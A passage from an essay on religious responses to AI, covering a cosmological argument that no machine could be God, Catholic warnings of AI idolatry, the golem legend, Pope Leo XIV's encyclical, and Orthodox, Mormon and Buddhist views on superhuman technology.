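2. Causes that depend on further causes can't go on without end, or nothing would account for any of them.
3. There must therefore be something that exists by its own nature and depends on nothing, and this is what people call God.
4. A machine's nature doesn't explain why it exists, so no machine is God.

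Gaining more power within the universe would not bring a machine any closer to being the universe's creator, just as a character who conquered every country in a novel would be no closer to becoming the novelist.

Many philosophers reject the second step. Bertrand Russell said in a 1948 radio debate that the universe is "just there, and that's all". But someone who agrees with Russell should conclude that there is no God of this kind, and that a computer couldn't become one. For a believer, the argument means that a superintelligence couldn't rival God, because it would depend on God exactly as a pebble does.

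### Idolatry

The Catholic Church's main warning is that people can still treat a machine as God. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments that Pope Francis approved, calls putting a human artefact in God's place idolatry. It suggests that AI may prove more seductive than the idols mocked in the Psalms, which "have mouths but do not speak", because AI can speak, or appears to. The note refers here to a verse in Revelation in which people are put to death for refusing to worship a talking image.

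Geraci (2024) reports good reason to think that ancient Egyptian priests used idols that moved or made sounds, some perhaps with a priest hidden inside. Worshippers who heard a hidden priest would have been listening to a human being without knowing it. The Vatican says the same is true of AI, because people build it, train it on human writing and keep it running. In its view, anyone who worships AI is really worshipping humanity, and becomes a slave to something people made.

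The German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach made almost the same argument about God in 1841, saying that people take their own best qualities, imagine them as a separate being and worship it. The Vatican can reply that God exists and idols are only objects, but that reply depends on the arguments for God's existence. The description of AI as a pale reflection of humanity is also a little less accurate now that reinforcement learning has led models to proofs no human had written. But the charge of idolatry doesn't rely on that description. The note quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man is better than the idol he makes because he is alive, and that argument doesn't depend on which of them is more intelligent.

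The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* makes the religious comparison but still says that the possibility of AI threatening human survival "demands serious attention", whereas some secular critics use the comparison to dismiss the danger. It does, however, describe misuse by malicious people as more pressing.

Muslims and Jews have their own versions of the warning. In the Qur'an, Abraham asks his people how they can worship what they have carved, when God made both them and the things they make. In a thirteenth-century Jewish story, retold by the historian Gershom Scholem, the prophet Jeremiah and his son make a golem, an artificial man brought to life with sacred letters. On its forehead are the words "The Lord God is truth". The golem scrapes off a letter with a knife, so that the words read "The Lord God is dead". When Jeremiah asks why, it answers that people used to honour God for making man,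 but now that Jeremiah and his son have made one too, people will say there is no God except the two of them. The golem tells them how to undo their work, and they turn it back into dust.

The golem expects people to worship the engineers rather than the machine. That may be the more realistic fear at present, since far more people admire the heads of AI companies than worship AI products.

### The encyclical and the preachers

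Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, wrote an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), it is about "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI, and he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the rights of industrial workers. A commentary with the same title explains that an encyclical carries the full weight of the Church's social teaching, as the earlier note did not, and that Leo treats AI as part of that teaching and not as a supplement to it.

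The choice of anniversary suggests that Leo is concerned with what AI does to people, as his predecessor's letter was concerned with what factories were doing to their workers. That letter did not have to settle what steam engines might become, and a pope can likewise defend workers and families against the misuse of AI without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

Metz found that the encyclical had not impressed people at A.G.I. House, a $68 million mansion near San Francisco where AI enthusiasts hold meetings. One of its founders said they wondered whether influence might run the other way, with the Vatican using AI to "create a New Jerusalem". The remark fits Geraci's argument closely, although it may have been half a joke.

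Other Christians took up the theme that autumn. The Christian Post's *Former Google exec warns AI could become idol* (2026) reports that the danger of AI becoming an idol keeps Vic Gundotra, a former Google executive who became a Catholic, awake at night. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, religionprof (2026) worries much less about a machine rebellion than about people treating the work of their hands as divine. The Christian Post's opinion piece *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026) says that Jesus will have the final word, but also asks how Christians can use AI to spread the Gospel.

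The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel says in Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* (2026) that AI cannot be conscious as people are, and that it has revived an ancient urge to "play God". The second claim is easier to defend if it doesn't depend on the first, because even a conscious machine would be a created thing, and worshipping it would still be idolatry.

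### Believers who welcome superhuman technology

Some believers think people ought to seek godlike powers. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise all its ancestors from the dead and to settle other planets to house them. Moravec and Kurzweil's hopes therefore had an openly Christian forerunner. Fedorov believed God had given people the work of resurrection, so he would not have seen it as a substitute for religion.

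Mormon transhumanists can go further because they don't accept classical theism. Joseph Smith, the founder of their faith, taught in 1844 that God was once as people are now, and that he organised the world from matter that already existed. Lincoln Cannon, who welcomed Bostrom's paper on the cosmic host, helped to found the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. Its members think technology may be one of the means by which people become like God. Aquinas's argument doesn't count against their view, since their God doesn't meet its definition either. Even so, they want humanity to grow into something divine, which is very different from building a machine to worship.

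Christians of other churches have also formed transhumanist groups, which argue that medicine and engineering can contribute to God's renewal of the world. The Vatican agrees up to a point, since *Antiqua et Nova* calls technological progress part of God's plan for creation. But the Vatican objects that transhumanists treat the body as an obstacle. In Catholic teaching, a person is body and soul together, so nobody could leave the body behind and remain a complete human being.

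Buddhists have less reason to be alarmed by a holy machine. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. Geraci (2010) warns against reading too much into this, because Mori thought everything has it and did not claim that robots would ever be conscious. In 2019 the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto introduced Mindar, a robot that preaches in the form of Kannon, the embodiment of compassion. Tensho Goto, a priest there, said that Buddhism means following a path, not believing in a god, so a machine could represent it just as a tree could.

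Buddhist scriptures contain gods, who live for an immense time and have great powers but remain mortal and unenlightened. In one early text, a monk wants to know where the elements of the world end, and goes up through the heavens to ask the Great Brahma. Brahma replies that he is the all-seeing creator and lord of everything. The monk says that this was not his question, and asks again. When the monk asks a third time, Brahma takes him by the arm, leads him out of earshot and admits that he doesn't know, and that he hadn't wanted to say so in front of the other gods because they believe he knows everything.
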